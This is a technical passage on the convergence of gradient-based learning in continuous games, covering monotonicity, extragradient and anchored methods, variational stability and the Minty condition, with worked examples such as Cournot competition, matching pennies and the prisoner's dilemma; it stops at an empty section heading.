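Economists call competition over quantities Cournot competition, after the mathematician who analysed it in 1838. Suppose two firms produce x₁ and x₂ and sell at the price 13 − x₁ − x₂. Each unit costs firm 1 one unit of money and firm 2 four. Firm 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) and firm 2 earns x₂(9 − x₁ − x₂), so

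F = (12 − 2x₁ − x₂, 9 − x₁ − 2x₂).

The Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1. Setting F to zero gives the only equilibrium, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2.

If both firms start at zero and use projected gradient ascent with a step size of ¼, they move as follows.

| Round | x₁ | x₂ | F₁ | F₂ | Distance to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
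| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 5.39 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 2.63 | 1.5 | −0.19 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 4.31 | 2.58 | 0.80 | −0.47 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 2.46 | 0.52 | −0.43 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4.92 | 2.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Firm 2 overshoots its equilibrium output and then cuts back as firm 1 expands, because the two eigenvalues produce different speeds of convergence. The error in total output falls by three quarters each round, while the error in the difference between the firms falls by only one quarter. With a step size above ⅔, total output would swing further from its equilibrium value every round. Mertikopoulos and Zhou calculate that with N firms, where each unit of output lowers the price by b, the eigenvalues are −b and −(N + 1)b, so games with more firms need smaller steps.

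Rosen's weights matter when the firms' outputs affect the price differently. If the price is a − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂, the Jacobian has rows (−2b₁, −b₂) and (−b₁, −2b₂). Its symmetric part is no longer negative definite once one coefficient is about 14 times the other, which could happen just because one firm's output is measured in tonnes and the other's in kilograms. With weights r₁ = b₁ and r₂ = b₂, the off-diagonal entries both become −b₁b₂, and the weighted matrix is negative definite for all positive b₁ and b₂.

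### When simple gradient ascent is enough

In continuous time, strict monotonicity makes the distance to the equilibrium x* fall. Away from the edges of the strategy set,

d/dt ½‖x − x*‖² = F(x) · (x − x*) < F(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0.

The first inequality follows from strict monotonicity and the second from the variational inequality, so the squared distance to the equilibrium is a Lyapunov function. Under Rosen's condition, the squared distance with player i's part weighted by rᵢ is also a Lyapunov function, so the players can follow F without knowing the weights.

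For discrete steps, let L again limit how fast F changes. Projection never increases the distance between two points, and x* is a fixed point of the rule. In a strongly monotone game this gives

‖x(t+1) − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) ‖x(t) − x*‖².

The factor is below 1 for any step size below 2μ/L², so the distance shrinks geometrically. Noisy gradients slow this down, but the players still converge if their steps shrink at a suitable rate. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses gradient ascent in strongly monotone games when the gradient errors are sometimes very large and correlated over time.

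If the game is merely monotone, μ is zero and the factor is 1 + η²L², which is above 1. In matching pennies, L is 4 and the bound equals the actual outward drift, a factor of 1 + 16η² per round. Shrinking the steps over time does not help. *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves that for a similar rotating field on a disc, single-step methods of the kind it studies do not converge in the last iterate under any schedule of step sizes.

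Strong monotonicity is more than simple gradient ascent needs. A game is co-coercive if, for some β > 0,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −(1/β)‖F(x) − F(y)‖².

The left side must then be clearly negative whenever F changes between two profiles, which rules out pure rotation. With steps below 2/β, the distance to equilibrium never grows. Smooth games with a concave potential are co-coercive, even if they have many equilibria. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) gives last-iterate bounds for simple gradient ascent with noisy gradients in co-coercive games.

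### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, converges in every monotone game with exact gradients. In each round, the trial step leads from x to y and the real step from x to x′:

y = Π(x + ηF(x)), x′ = Π(x + ηF(y)).

The proof is short when no projection is needed and F(x*) = 0. Expanding the square gives

‖x′ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² + 2ηF(y) · (x − x*) + η²‖F(y)‖².

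Now write x − x* as (y − x*) − ηF(x). Monotonicity gives F(y) · (y − x*) ≤ 0, so we can drop that term, and what remains is at most

‖x − x*‖² + η²‖F(y) − F(x)‖² − η²‖F(x)‖².

The trial step has length η‖F(x)‖, so F changes by at most Lη‖F(x)‖ along it. Therefore

‖x′ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(x)‖².

With any step size below 1/L, the players get closer to equilibrium in every round until F(x) is zero. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, the distance falls by about 7.0 percent a round, whereas simple gradient ascent increases it by 7.7 percent.

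The method needs two gradients per round, one of them at a profile that the players only try out. In a repeated game, each player normally sees one gradient, at the profile everyone actually played. The optimistic gradient method, which Leonid Popov published in 1980, replaces the missing gradient with the previous round's:

y(t) = Π(x(t) + ηF(y(t−1))), x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + ηF(y(t))).

Here the players play y(t) and keep x(t) only as a record. If play changes slowly, the old gradient is close to the one a new trial would have given them.

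Both methods need a suitable step size. In an example from *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021), two players each choose a number between −4 and 8. One player's payoff is the product of the numbers, and the other's is minus that product. The optimistic method converges to the equilibrium at zero for step sizes below 1/√3, or about 0.58. At 0.7, neither play nor its time average approaches the equilibrium. Players who don't know L could easily choose too large a step. The paper therefore has each player set the step size to 1 divided by the square root of a constant plus the sum of all squared changes in that player's own gradient. As play settles down, the gradients stop changing and the step size levels off. Hsieh and colleagues prove that with this rule, play converges in every monotone game and each player's total regret stays bounded.

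Another remedy, anchoring, adds a pull towards the starting point that weakens over time:

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + ηₜF(x(t)) + βₜ(x(0) − x(t))).

*Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (Sohrabi, You and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. The pull has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the game with this penalty is strongly monotone. As βₜ goes to zero, the penalty disappears and so does the bias it causes.

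### How fast play converges

Researchers usually measure progress by the residual, which is the length of F(x) when x is inside the strategy set. At the boundary, the residual leaves out the part of F(x) that points straight out of the set. In a monotone game on a bounded set, a player can gain at most the residual times the diameter of the set by deviating. The table shows how the residual of the last iterate shrinks with the number of rounds T, up to constants.

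| Gradients | Learning rule | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Simple gradient ascent | May not shrink |
| Exact | Extragradient, optimistic or anchored | 1/√T |
| Exact | Look-ahead combined with anchoring | 1/T |
| Noisy, one per round | Anchored | 1/T^(1/4) |
| Noisy, two per round with the same noise | Anchored, with variance reduction | 1/√T |

With exact gradients, 1/T is the best possible rate in general. Whether anchoring alone achieves it was an open question until April 2026, when *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) proved that it does in two-player zero-sum games with unbounded strategies. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof autonomously and wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) extended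 the result to monotone problems with constraints in the same month.

Noise can stop the look-ahead methods from converging to equilibrium. In matching pennies, a look-ahead step of size η reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about 16η², while the noise in the real step adds an amount also proportional to η². Smaller steps shrink both effects by the same factor, so the players end up at a typical distance from equilibrium that depends on the noise and not on η. One solution is to make the trial step much larger than the real step, so that the correction is large relative to the noise.

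Anchoring also works with a single noisy gradient per round. Sohrabi and colleagues proved a rate of 1/T^(1/4) for problems without constraints. For bounded strategy sets, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Regularized Gradient Methods for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Ito, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proved the same rate if the players know in advance how many rounds they will play, and 1/T^(1/5) otherwise. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, September 2026) removed this gap with a pull toward the anchor that shrinks like 1/t and steps that shrink like 1/t^(3/4). Convergence is still slow, since cutting the residual to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The paper's regret bound, of order T^(3/4), is also weaker than the √T that the best no-regret rules guarantee.

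The faster rate under noise requires gradients at two different profiles under the same random event. This is possible with stored data, but a bidder in a live market cannot replay a round with a different bid. The error has one part that would remain without noise and another that the noise causes. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also proves that no method using a fixed number of gradients per round can achieve the best possible rate for both parts at once, even if it can reuse the same random event. Such a method must lose roughly a logarithmic factor.

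### An auction that passes

The Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, divides a resource such as network bandwidth. Each bidder i submits a bid bᵢ, pays it, and receives a share of the resource proportional to it. Hsieh and colleagues include an entry barrier c > 0, which works like a fixed bid by the seller. If bidder i values the whole resource at gᵢ, and S = c + b₁ + … + bₙ, then

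uᵢ = gᵢbᵢ/S − bᵢ and Fᵢ = gᵢ(S − bᵢ)/S² − 1.

For example, if c = 1 and two bidders each value the resource at 4.5, both bid 1 in equilibrium. Each receives a third of the resource, worth 1.5, and the last third stays unsold.

Hsieh and colleagues state that this game satisfies Rosen's condition. To check it, take the weights rᵢ = 1/gᵢ. For any change v in the bids, let V be the sum of the vᵢ and B the sum of the bᵢvᵢ. If J now stands for the weighted Jacobian, differentiating F gives

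S³ · vᵀJv = 2BV − SV² − S‖v‖².

Since 2BV ≤ SV² + B²/S and B² ≤ ‖b‖²‖v‖², the right side is at most −(S − ‖b‖²/S)‖v‖². The barrier keeps ‖b‖ below S, so this bound is negative for every non-zero v. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any number of bidders and any positive values gᵢ. In a simulation by Hsieh and colleagues with 20 bidders, six resources and limited budgets, adaptive optimistic learners converged.

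The barrier is necessary for this proof. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) show in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* that without it the Jacobian test fails for two bidders whenever one of them bids zero, whatever the weights. The other bidder then gets the whole resource for any positive bid, so F₁ stays at −1 instead of falling as that bid rises. Altman and colleagues prove uniqueness in this case with a weaker condition that compares the bidders' shares instead of their bids.

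The proof also relies on how the mechanism allocates the resource. A slightly higher bid brings a slightly larger share, so F has derivatives everywhere. Each further increase in the bid adds less to the share. The bidders' effects on each other largely cancel. With two equal bidders, the one bidding more discourages the other by raising its bid, while the one bidding less encourages the other by the same amount, apart from a term due to the barrier. The bidders also have no private information that affects their strategies, so each strategy is a single number for each resource. First-price and second-price auctions, which give the whole item to the highest bidder and use bid functions as strategies, are not monotone.

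## Variational stability and the Minty condition

Monotonicity restricts how the game gradients at any two profiles compare. The convergence proofs for monotone games use it only to show that the gradient at current play points towards the equilibrium x*. Variational stability assumes only this property, so it also covers some games that are not monotone. In finite games, it holds at exactly the strict equilibria. The Minty condition is weaker still, and simple gradient ascent can fail under it, although more elaborate methods succeed.

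### Two definitions

In a strictly monotone game with equilibrium x*, F(x) · (x − x*) is negative at every other profile x. Mertikopoulos and Zhou turned this consequence into a definition. A profile x* is globally variationally stable if

F(x) · (x − x*) < 0 for every profile x other than x*.

The point x* is locally variationally stable if the inequality holds for every other x in some neighbourhood of x*. Geometrically, this means that the gradient at x makes an acute angle with the direction from x to x*.

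The Minty condition, named after the mathematician George Minty, requires only that some x* satisfies

F(x) · (x − x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x.

Such an x* is a Minty point. The inequality must hold at every profile, but at profiles other than x* the gradient may vanish or be at a right angle to the direction towards x*. In matching pennies the product is zero at every profile, so the equilibrium in the centre is a Minty point but is not variationally stable, even locally.

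Both definitions are more demanding than the variational inequality because they evaluate the gradient at current play x rather than at x*. Suppose player i alone moves away from a Minty point x* along a straight line. At each point on the way, only player i's strategy differs from x*, so by the Minty inequality player i's payoff is not rising in the direction of travel. No deviation can therefore raise player i's payoff, and x* is a Nash equilibrium even if the payoffs are not concave.

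A globally variationally stable x* is also the only equilibrium. If y were another equilibrium, the variational inequality at y would give F(y) · (x* − y) ≤ 0, but the stability of x* makes this product positive. When x* is only locally stable, the same argument rules out only other equilibria near x*.

Some games have a whole set of equilibria, for example when a concave potential has a flat top. Mertikopoulos and Zhou therefore extend the definition to sets. The inequality must hold for every x* in the set, with equality only when x is also in the set. They prove that every variationally stable set is convex.

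### The origin in biology

Mertikopoulos and Zhou modelled their definition on evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals rarely fight to the death. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population uses it, a small group of mutants with a different strategy does worse than the rest. Let x be the shares of the population that use each action, and let v(x) list the payoffs of the actions. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund showed in 1979 that x* is evolutionarily stable exactly when

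v(x) · x* > v(x) · x for every other x near x*.

In words, x* would earn more against the current population than the population earns on average. Moving both terms to one side and writing v for F gives local variational stability.

In the hawk–dove game, two animals meet over food worth 2. Two hawks fight and get −1 each on average, a hawk takes all the food from a dove, and two doves share it equally. If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. With x* = ½, the product is (h − ½)(1 − 2h) = −2(h − ½)², which is negative for every other h, so an even mixture of hawks and doves is stable.

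The same payoffs give a different result for two separate players who choose hawk with probabilities p and q. The product is −4(p − ½)(q − ½), which is positive when one player is above one half and the other below, so the mixed equilibrium is not variationally stable. Any such difference grows until one player always chooses hawk and the other always chooses dove. In symmetric self-play, both players share one strategy, so p equals q. The product becomes −4(p − ½)², and the equilibrium is variationally stable again.

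### Why the distance to equilibrium falls

As in the proof for strictly monotone games, the chain rule gives, in continuous time,

d/dt ½‖x − x*‖² = F(x) · (x − x*).

The right side is the expression in the definition, so x* is variationally stable on a region exactly when the distance to x* falls at every other point of that region. Bichler and colleagues express this by saying that the squared distance is a Lyapunov function there. An equilibrium without this property can still be stable if some other Lyapunov function exists.

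The argument also holds at the boundary of the strategy set, where the players drop the part n of the gradient that points straight out of the set. Since x* is in the set, n · (x − x*) is never negative, so removing n never slows the fall in the distance to x*.

With local stability, play may leave the region where the inequality holds. In the earlier game with standards A and B, F = (3q − 1, 3p − 1). For the equilibrium where both players choose A, the product is 6pq − 4p − 4q + 2. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.26 it equals −0.016, so the distance to A is falling. But p + q is just below ⅔, so the players end at B.

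If the inequality holds throughout a ball around x*, a profile that starts inside the ball cannot leave it, because its distance to x* keeps falling. Here, the largest such ball around A has a radius of about 0.94 and just touches the saddle point at p = q = ⅓. From every starting point inside it, the players end at A.

Bichler and colleagues apply the same method to a Tullock contest, a smooth variant of the all-pay auction. Two bidders bid b₁ and b₂, and both pay their bids. Bidder 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability b₁²/(b₁² + b₂²). In equilibrium both bid ½. The inequality holds within a distance of ⅓ from this equilibrium, so bidders who start within that distance converge to it. The inequality fails at bids of 0.05 and 0.5, where the low bidder is so far behind that they would earn more by bidding even less.

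### Steps of fixed size

In discrete time, the pull towards x* must outweigh the error that each step introduces. Suppose two players choose numbers a and b between −1 and 1, with payoffs ab − a⁴/4 and −ab − b⁴/4. With x* = 0, F(x) · (x − x*) = −a⁴ − b⁴, so zero is globally variationally stable. Close to zero, however, this pull is tiny compared with the rotation from the terms ab and −ab. With a step size of 0.1, every step that starts less than 0.22 from zero takes the players further away from it.

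Strong variational stability rules this out by requiring, for some α > 0,

F(x) · (x − x*) ≤ −α‖x − x*‖².

Bichler and colleagues state that projected gradient ascent then converges for every step size η below 2α/L², where L again bounds how fast F changes. Their proof drops a term that is zero only when F(x*) · (x − x*) is zero, which is true when the equilibrium is in the interior. A slightly different argument also covers equilibria on the boundary.

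Let x′ be the profile that follows x. Because x′ is the nearest allowed point to x + ηF(x),

‖x′ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − ‖x′ − x‖² + 2ηF(x) · (x′ − x*).

Now replace F(x) by F(x′) in the last term. This changes the term by at most 2ηL‖x′ − x‖‖x′ − x*‖, which is no more than ‖x′ − x‖² + η²L²‖x′ − x*‖². The two copies of ‖x′ − x‖² cancel. Applying strong stability at x′ leaves

(1 + 2ηα − η²L²) ‖x′ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖².

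The factor on the left exceeds 1 exactly when η is below 2α/L², and the distance then shrinks geometrically. If strong stability holds only near x*, the same result holds for players who start close enough to x*.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Let p and q be the probabilities of cooperation. Then F = (−1 − q, −1 − p), and both players defect in the only equilibrium, so x − x* = (p, q) and

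F(x) · (x − x*) = −p − q − 2pq.

This is negative unless p and q are both zero, so defection is globally variationally stable. It is strongly stable with α = 1, because p ≥ p² and q ≥ q² for probabilities. Since L is 1, any step size below 2 satisfies the bound. If both players start by cooperating with probability 1 and use a step size of 0.1, their probabilities of cooperating fall to 0.80, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.06, and reach zero in round 7.

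The game is not monotone, because (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) is positive if p rises and q falls by the same small amount. Stability also does not depend on how well the players do, since they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

In any finite game, the product has a simple meaning. Each payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so

F(x) · (x − x*) = Σᵢ ( uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ).

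With its sign reversed, this is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to x* while the others stayed put. Some players may lose by switching, as long as the sum is positive. If x* is pure, Bichler and colleagues show that checking the other pure profiles is enough, because the sum at a mixed profile is an average of the sums at pure ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sums before the sign is reversed are −4 when both players cooperate and −1 when only one does.

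### Dual averaging with noisy gradients

Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove their main results for dual averaging. Let Y(t) be the players' running totals of past gradients, γₜ the step size in round t, and h the penalty on extreme strategies. Then

x(t) = the profile x that maximises Y(t) · x − h(x),
Y(t+1) = Y(t) + γₜ(F(x(t)) + noise).

The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. The quadratic and entropy penalties both meet this condition, as well as a technical one on how h behaves near the edges. Given the history of play, the noise must average zero and have bounded variance, but errors in different rounds may otherwise depend on each other. With noise, F must also change at a bounded rate.

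| Gradients | Stability of x* | Step sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Global | Σγₜ²/Σγₜ → 0 | Play converges from every start |
| Exact | Local | The same, and small enough | Play converges from nearby starts |
| Noisy | Global | Σγₜ infinite, Σγₜ² finite | Play converges with probability one |
| Noisy | Local | The same, and small enough | Play converges from nearby starts with probability at least 1 − δ |

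The results establish last-iterate convergence and also hold for stable sets. Step sizes of 1/t^β work for exact gradients if 0 < β ≤ 1. With noise, β must also be above ½. The sum of the steps must be infinite because the players could otherwise stop short of x*, and the sum of the squared steps must be finite to keep the accumulated noise finite. Under local stability, a few unlucky errors can push the players out of the region where the gradient points towards x*, and they may never return. Smaller steps make this less likely but cannot rule it out, which is why the local result includes δ.

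The distance to x* is not a suitable Lyapunov function for this rule, because it can stay constant while a player makes progress. Suppose a single player chooses a number between 0 and 1, with a quadratic penalty, and the running total of gradients is −3, so the player chooses 0. If x* is 1 and the gradient turns positive, the total rises, but the player stays at 0, at distance 1 from x*, until the total is positive.

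Mertikopoulos and Zhou measure this progress with the Fenchel coupling,

C(x*, Y) = h(x*) + max over x of ( Y · x − h(x) ) − Y · x*.

The player's current strategy maximises Y · x − h(x), and the coupling is the amount by which x* falls short of that maximum. It is never negative and is zero only when the player is at x*. In the example, it falls from 3.5 to 0.5 as the total rises from −3 to 0. With a quadratic penalty and strategies away from the edges, it equals half the squared distance from x*. In continuous time it changes at the rate F(x) · (x − x*), so variational stability has the same effect on the coupling as it had on the distance.

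In discrete time, each round adds three terms to the coupling: γₜF(x) · (x − x*), which is negative; an error term that averages zero; and a term of order γₜ² from the length of the step. If the players stayed away from x* forever, the negative terms would add up to minus infinity while the rest stayed comparatively small. But the coupling cannot be negative, so the players must come close to x* again and again. To show that they eventually stay there, Mertikopoulos and Zhou compare play with the continuous-time path, which play follows more and more closely as the steps shrink.

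With a well-chosen step size, the expected average of F(x) · (x* − x) over T rounds is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of order 1/√T. Convergence is faster when x* is a corner of the strategy set and every move away from it lowers some player's payoff at a positive rate. In that case, play with a quadratic penalty reaches x* exactly after finitely many rounds, with high probability. Exponential weights cannot reach x* exactly because they never reduce a probability to zero.

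### Strict equilibria in finite games

Mertikopoulos and Zhou also prove that, in a finite game, a profile is locally variationally stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

Suppose x* is a strict equilibrium. It is then pure, and any player who switches to another action loses at least some amount g > 0. This loss is still at least g/2 when the players' strategies are close to x*. If player i puts total probability δᵢ on other actions, that player therefore contributes at most −(g/2)δᵢ to F(x) · (x − x*). That player's contribution to the squared distance from x* is at most 2δᵢ, so x* is strongly stable near x* with α = g/4. Projected gradient ascent with small steps and dual averaging therefore both converge from nearby.

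Now suppose x* is an equilibrium but not strict. Then some player uses an action a and has another action b with the same payoff. If that player moves a little probability from a to b while everybody else stays at x*, the player's payoff does not change. So F(x) · (x − x*) is zero at the resulting profile x, which differs from x*, and x* is not variationally stable.

No mixed equilibrium of a finite game is variationally stable, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions used, so the equilibrium is not strict. Pure equilibria with ties fail as well, and changing how we model a game can create such ties. In an example from Bichler and colleagues, two firms without costs sell at the price 1 − ½x₁ − ½x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities they produce. If they can produce any quantity from 0 to 1, the game is strongly monotone and both produce ⅔ in equilibrium. If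 they can produce only multiples of 1/7, there are three pure equilibria, at (4/7, 5/7), (5/7, 4/7) and (5/7, 5/7), and each has a tie.

The set version of stability also fails for these firms. In every equilibrium at least one firm produces 5/7, while the other may randomise between 4/7 and 5/7. The equilibria therefore form an L shape, which is not convex, whereas a variationally stable set must be convex.

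Strictness also guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points. Bichler and colleagues add a third action to matching pennies. If both players choose it, each earns a positive amount, but a player who chooses it alone loses more than a penny. Choosing the new action together is the game's only strict equilibrium. But if the players start by mixing only heads and tails, the new action is always the worst choice, and they can keep circling under continuous-time gradient dynamics.

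### Why players do not settle at mixed equilibria

Variational stability is only a sufficient condition for convergence, so players might still converge to a mixed equilibrium even though the condition fails there. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, rule this out for dual averaging with persistent noise, at least in a strong sense of convergence. They call an equilibrium stable and attracting if players who start close enough stay as close as required and converge to it, with probability as near to one as required. They prove that an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is strict.

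The positive half of the theorem also holds under bandit feedback, where players see only their own payoffs. Each player estimates the payoff of the action played as the payoff received divided by the probability of playing that action, and estimates the payoff of every other action as zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy when probabilities are small, so players also choose an action uniformly at random with a small probability εₜ. Convergence near strict equilibria requires the sums of γₜεₜ and γₜ²/εₜ over t to be finite. For example, γₜ can shrink slightly faster than 1/t^(2/3) and εₜ slightly faster than 1/t^(1/3).

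The negative half assumes that noise persists at a mixed equilibrium, meaning that with positive probability some player observes clearly different payoffs for two actions that the equilibrium uses. In matching pennies this happens in every round. Heads and tails are equally good on average, but against the side the opponent shows, one wins a penny and the other loses one. Such a difference shifts the player's running totals and hence the strategy. The strategy could stay very close to the equilibrium only if the observed difference were almost zero.

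This argument works for any step sizes, but the neighbourhood it uses is only about as small as a single step. It proves that players cannot be relied on to stay arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium, but not that they end up far away. Giannou and colleagues relate their result to a 2020 theorem on dual averaging in continuous time without noise. In that setting, the dynamics preserve volume in a suitable space of running totals, so a whole neighbourhood of starting points cannot contract to a single mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, play circles the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

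### What the Minty condition alone guarantees

Under the Minty condition, the distance to a Minty point never grows in continuous time, but it may not shrink either. For example, matching pennies satisfies the condition, yet simple gradient ascent does not converge to the equilibrium.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. With the earlier payoff x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the slope never points away from x = 1, so 1 is a Minty point. But a player who starts below 0 and takes small steps converges to 0, where the slope is zero. Global variational stability would rule this out because it requires the gradient to be nonzero at every profile other than x*.

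Extragradient methods prevent circling. The earlier proof for monotone games used monotonicity only to show that F(y) · (y − x*) ≤ 0 at the trial point y, which is the Minty inequality. The method therefore approaches a solution of the variational inequality in every game that meets the Minty condition. If payoffs are concave, this solution is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the Minty point. Without concavity, it may be a point like x = 0 in the last example.

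The number of rounds these methods need grows polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the remaining error. If it grows like 1/ε², for instance, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions d and in log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of digits. The algorithm finds a profile a with F(a) · (x − a) ≤ ε for all x.

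The algorithm adapts the ellipsoid method, a classical way of searching a convex set. The Minty points form a convex set, although the solutions of the variational inequality may not. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every Minty point and tests whether its centre is an ε-solution. If it is not, the gradient there shows which side of the centre the Minty points lie on. The algorithm discards the other half and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(5d)).

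This is not yet enough. There may be just one Minty point, which has no volume, so the ellipsoid could shrink forever without the algorithm finding a solution. Anagnostides and colleagues solve the problem with a trial step, as in the extragradient method. They move from a to y = Π(a + ηF(a)) with η = 1/(2L) and cut with the gradient at y instead. For every Minty point x*,

F(y) · (x* − a) ≥ F(y) · (y − a) ≥ F(a) · (y − a) − L‖y − a‖² ≥ L‖y − a‖².

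The first inequality is the Minty condition at y, and the last follows from the projection. Since a is not an ε-solution, y − a cannot be too short, so every Minty point is at least some minimum distance from the cut. The ellipsoid therefore contains a small ball until the algorithm finds an ε-solution, which must happen before the ellipsoid's volume falls below the ball's. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an example in which the ellipsoid method fails without the trial step, just as simple gradient ascent fails in matching pennies.

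This is a large improvement as a method of computing equilibria, but it does not describe how independent players learn, because a central coordinator has to evaluate all players' gradients at profiles selected by the algorithm and maintain the ellipsoid.

One application is to harmonic games, in which the players' interests conflict in a balanced way. Each such game has a profile x* in which every player uses every action. At any profile, the players' gains from switching individually to their strategies in x* sum to zero when multiplied by certain fixed positive weights. Matching pennies is harmonic. With suitable weights, these games meet the Minty condition, and Anagnostides and colleagues obtain the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria in harmonic games with many players, if the expected payoffs are easy to compute.

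### Testing for a Minty point

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a game fails the Minty condition exactly when there is a probability distribution over profiles from which the players would lose in total by deviating, where each player's loss is measured by having that player alone commit in advance to a fixed strategy, and the total is a strict loss whichever strategies they choose. In the game with standards A and B, suppose a coin toss decides whether both players choose A or both choose B. Each earns 1.5 on average. If one player committed in advance while the other still followed the coin, the player who committed would earn 1 from A or 0.5 from B. This game therefore has no Minty point, even though it has a potential and two strict equilibria.

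The Minty condition holds in a finite game exactly when the players' regrets can never add up to a negative number, however we weight the rounds. This means that the players as a group cannot do better than their best fixed actions in hindsight. The coordination game fails the condition because the players can do better by switching between A and B together.

For a finite game with all payoffs listed, we can search for such a distribution by solving a linear program whose size is polynomial in the number of action profiles. If none exists, the game has a Minty point, which can also be computed efficiently. For games in general, however, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete, even with two players and concave payoffs, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

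The algorithm can be used without first testing whether the Minty condition holds. If it does not find an ε-solution, a small extension of the algorithm produces a distribution that proves the condition false. The algorithm looks for a solution of the variational inequality rather than a Minty point because the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a Minty point can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if one is certain to exist.

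## How the conditions relate

A concave potential guarantees monotonicity, which guarantees the Minty condition. A non-concave potential guarantees neither. Learning can converge in games that meet none of these conditions, and some of those games satisfy other sufficient conditions.

### Implications and counterexamples

Mertikopoulos and Zhou order the main conditions in a chain of implications, from a concave potential through monotonicity and stability to Nash equilibrium. The table extends this chain, with x* denoting an equilibrium. The last column gives a game in which the converse fails.

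| Condition | What it implies | Reason | Converse fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave exact potential | Monotone game | The game Jacobian is the potential's matrix of second derivatives, which has no positive eigenvalues | Matching pennies |
| Strictly monotone game | Monotone game | A strict inequality implies the weak one | Matching pennies |
| Monotone game | Minty condition at every equilibrium | F(x)·(x − x*) ≤ F(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
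| Strictly monotone game | Global variational stability | The same, with the first inequality strict | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Global variational stability | Minty condition | A strict inequality implies the weak one | Matching pennies |
| Global variational stability | Local variational stability | The inequality holds in every neighbourhood | Battle of the sexes |
| Minty point | Nash equilibrium | No player's payoff rises on the way out from x* | Battle of the sexes |
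| Local variational stability | Nearby paths converge in continuous time | The squared distance to x* is a Lyapunov function | Spiral game |

A smooth game with an exact potential is monotone only if the potential is concave, because both properties depend on the eigenvalues of the same symmetric matrix. Without concavity, a potential game can still be variationally stable. In an example from Mertikopoulos and Zhou, a single player chooses two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − √(1 + x₁) − √(1 + x₂). The payoff falls as either number rises, so the gradient points towards the origin everywhere. But the payoff falls more slowly as the numbers grow, so its slopes increase and the game is not monotone.

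### Battle of the sexes

Two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. At the opera they earn 3 and 2, at football 2 and 3, and if they go to different places they earn nothing. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing the opera. Then

F = (5q − 2, 5p − 3), with the exact potential Φ = 5pq − 2p − 3q.

If we measured one player's payoffs in different units, Φ would become a weighted potential. The game is not monotone, for the same reason as the earlier game with standards A and B. Matching pennies, by contrast, is monotone but does not have even an ordinal potential.

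Battle of the sexes also has no Minty point, and neither does any other finite game with two strict equilibria. At a strict equilibrium y, any player who switches to another strategy gets a lower payoff, so F(y)·(y − x*) is positive for every x* other than y. The Minty inequality at y therefore holds only if x* = y, and x* cannot equal both equilibria.

In continuous time, learning in this game still reaches a strict equilibrium from almost every starting point, as it does with standards A and B. The players settle on the opera if p + q starts above 1, and on football if it starts below 1.

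### The spiral game

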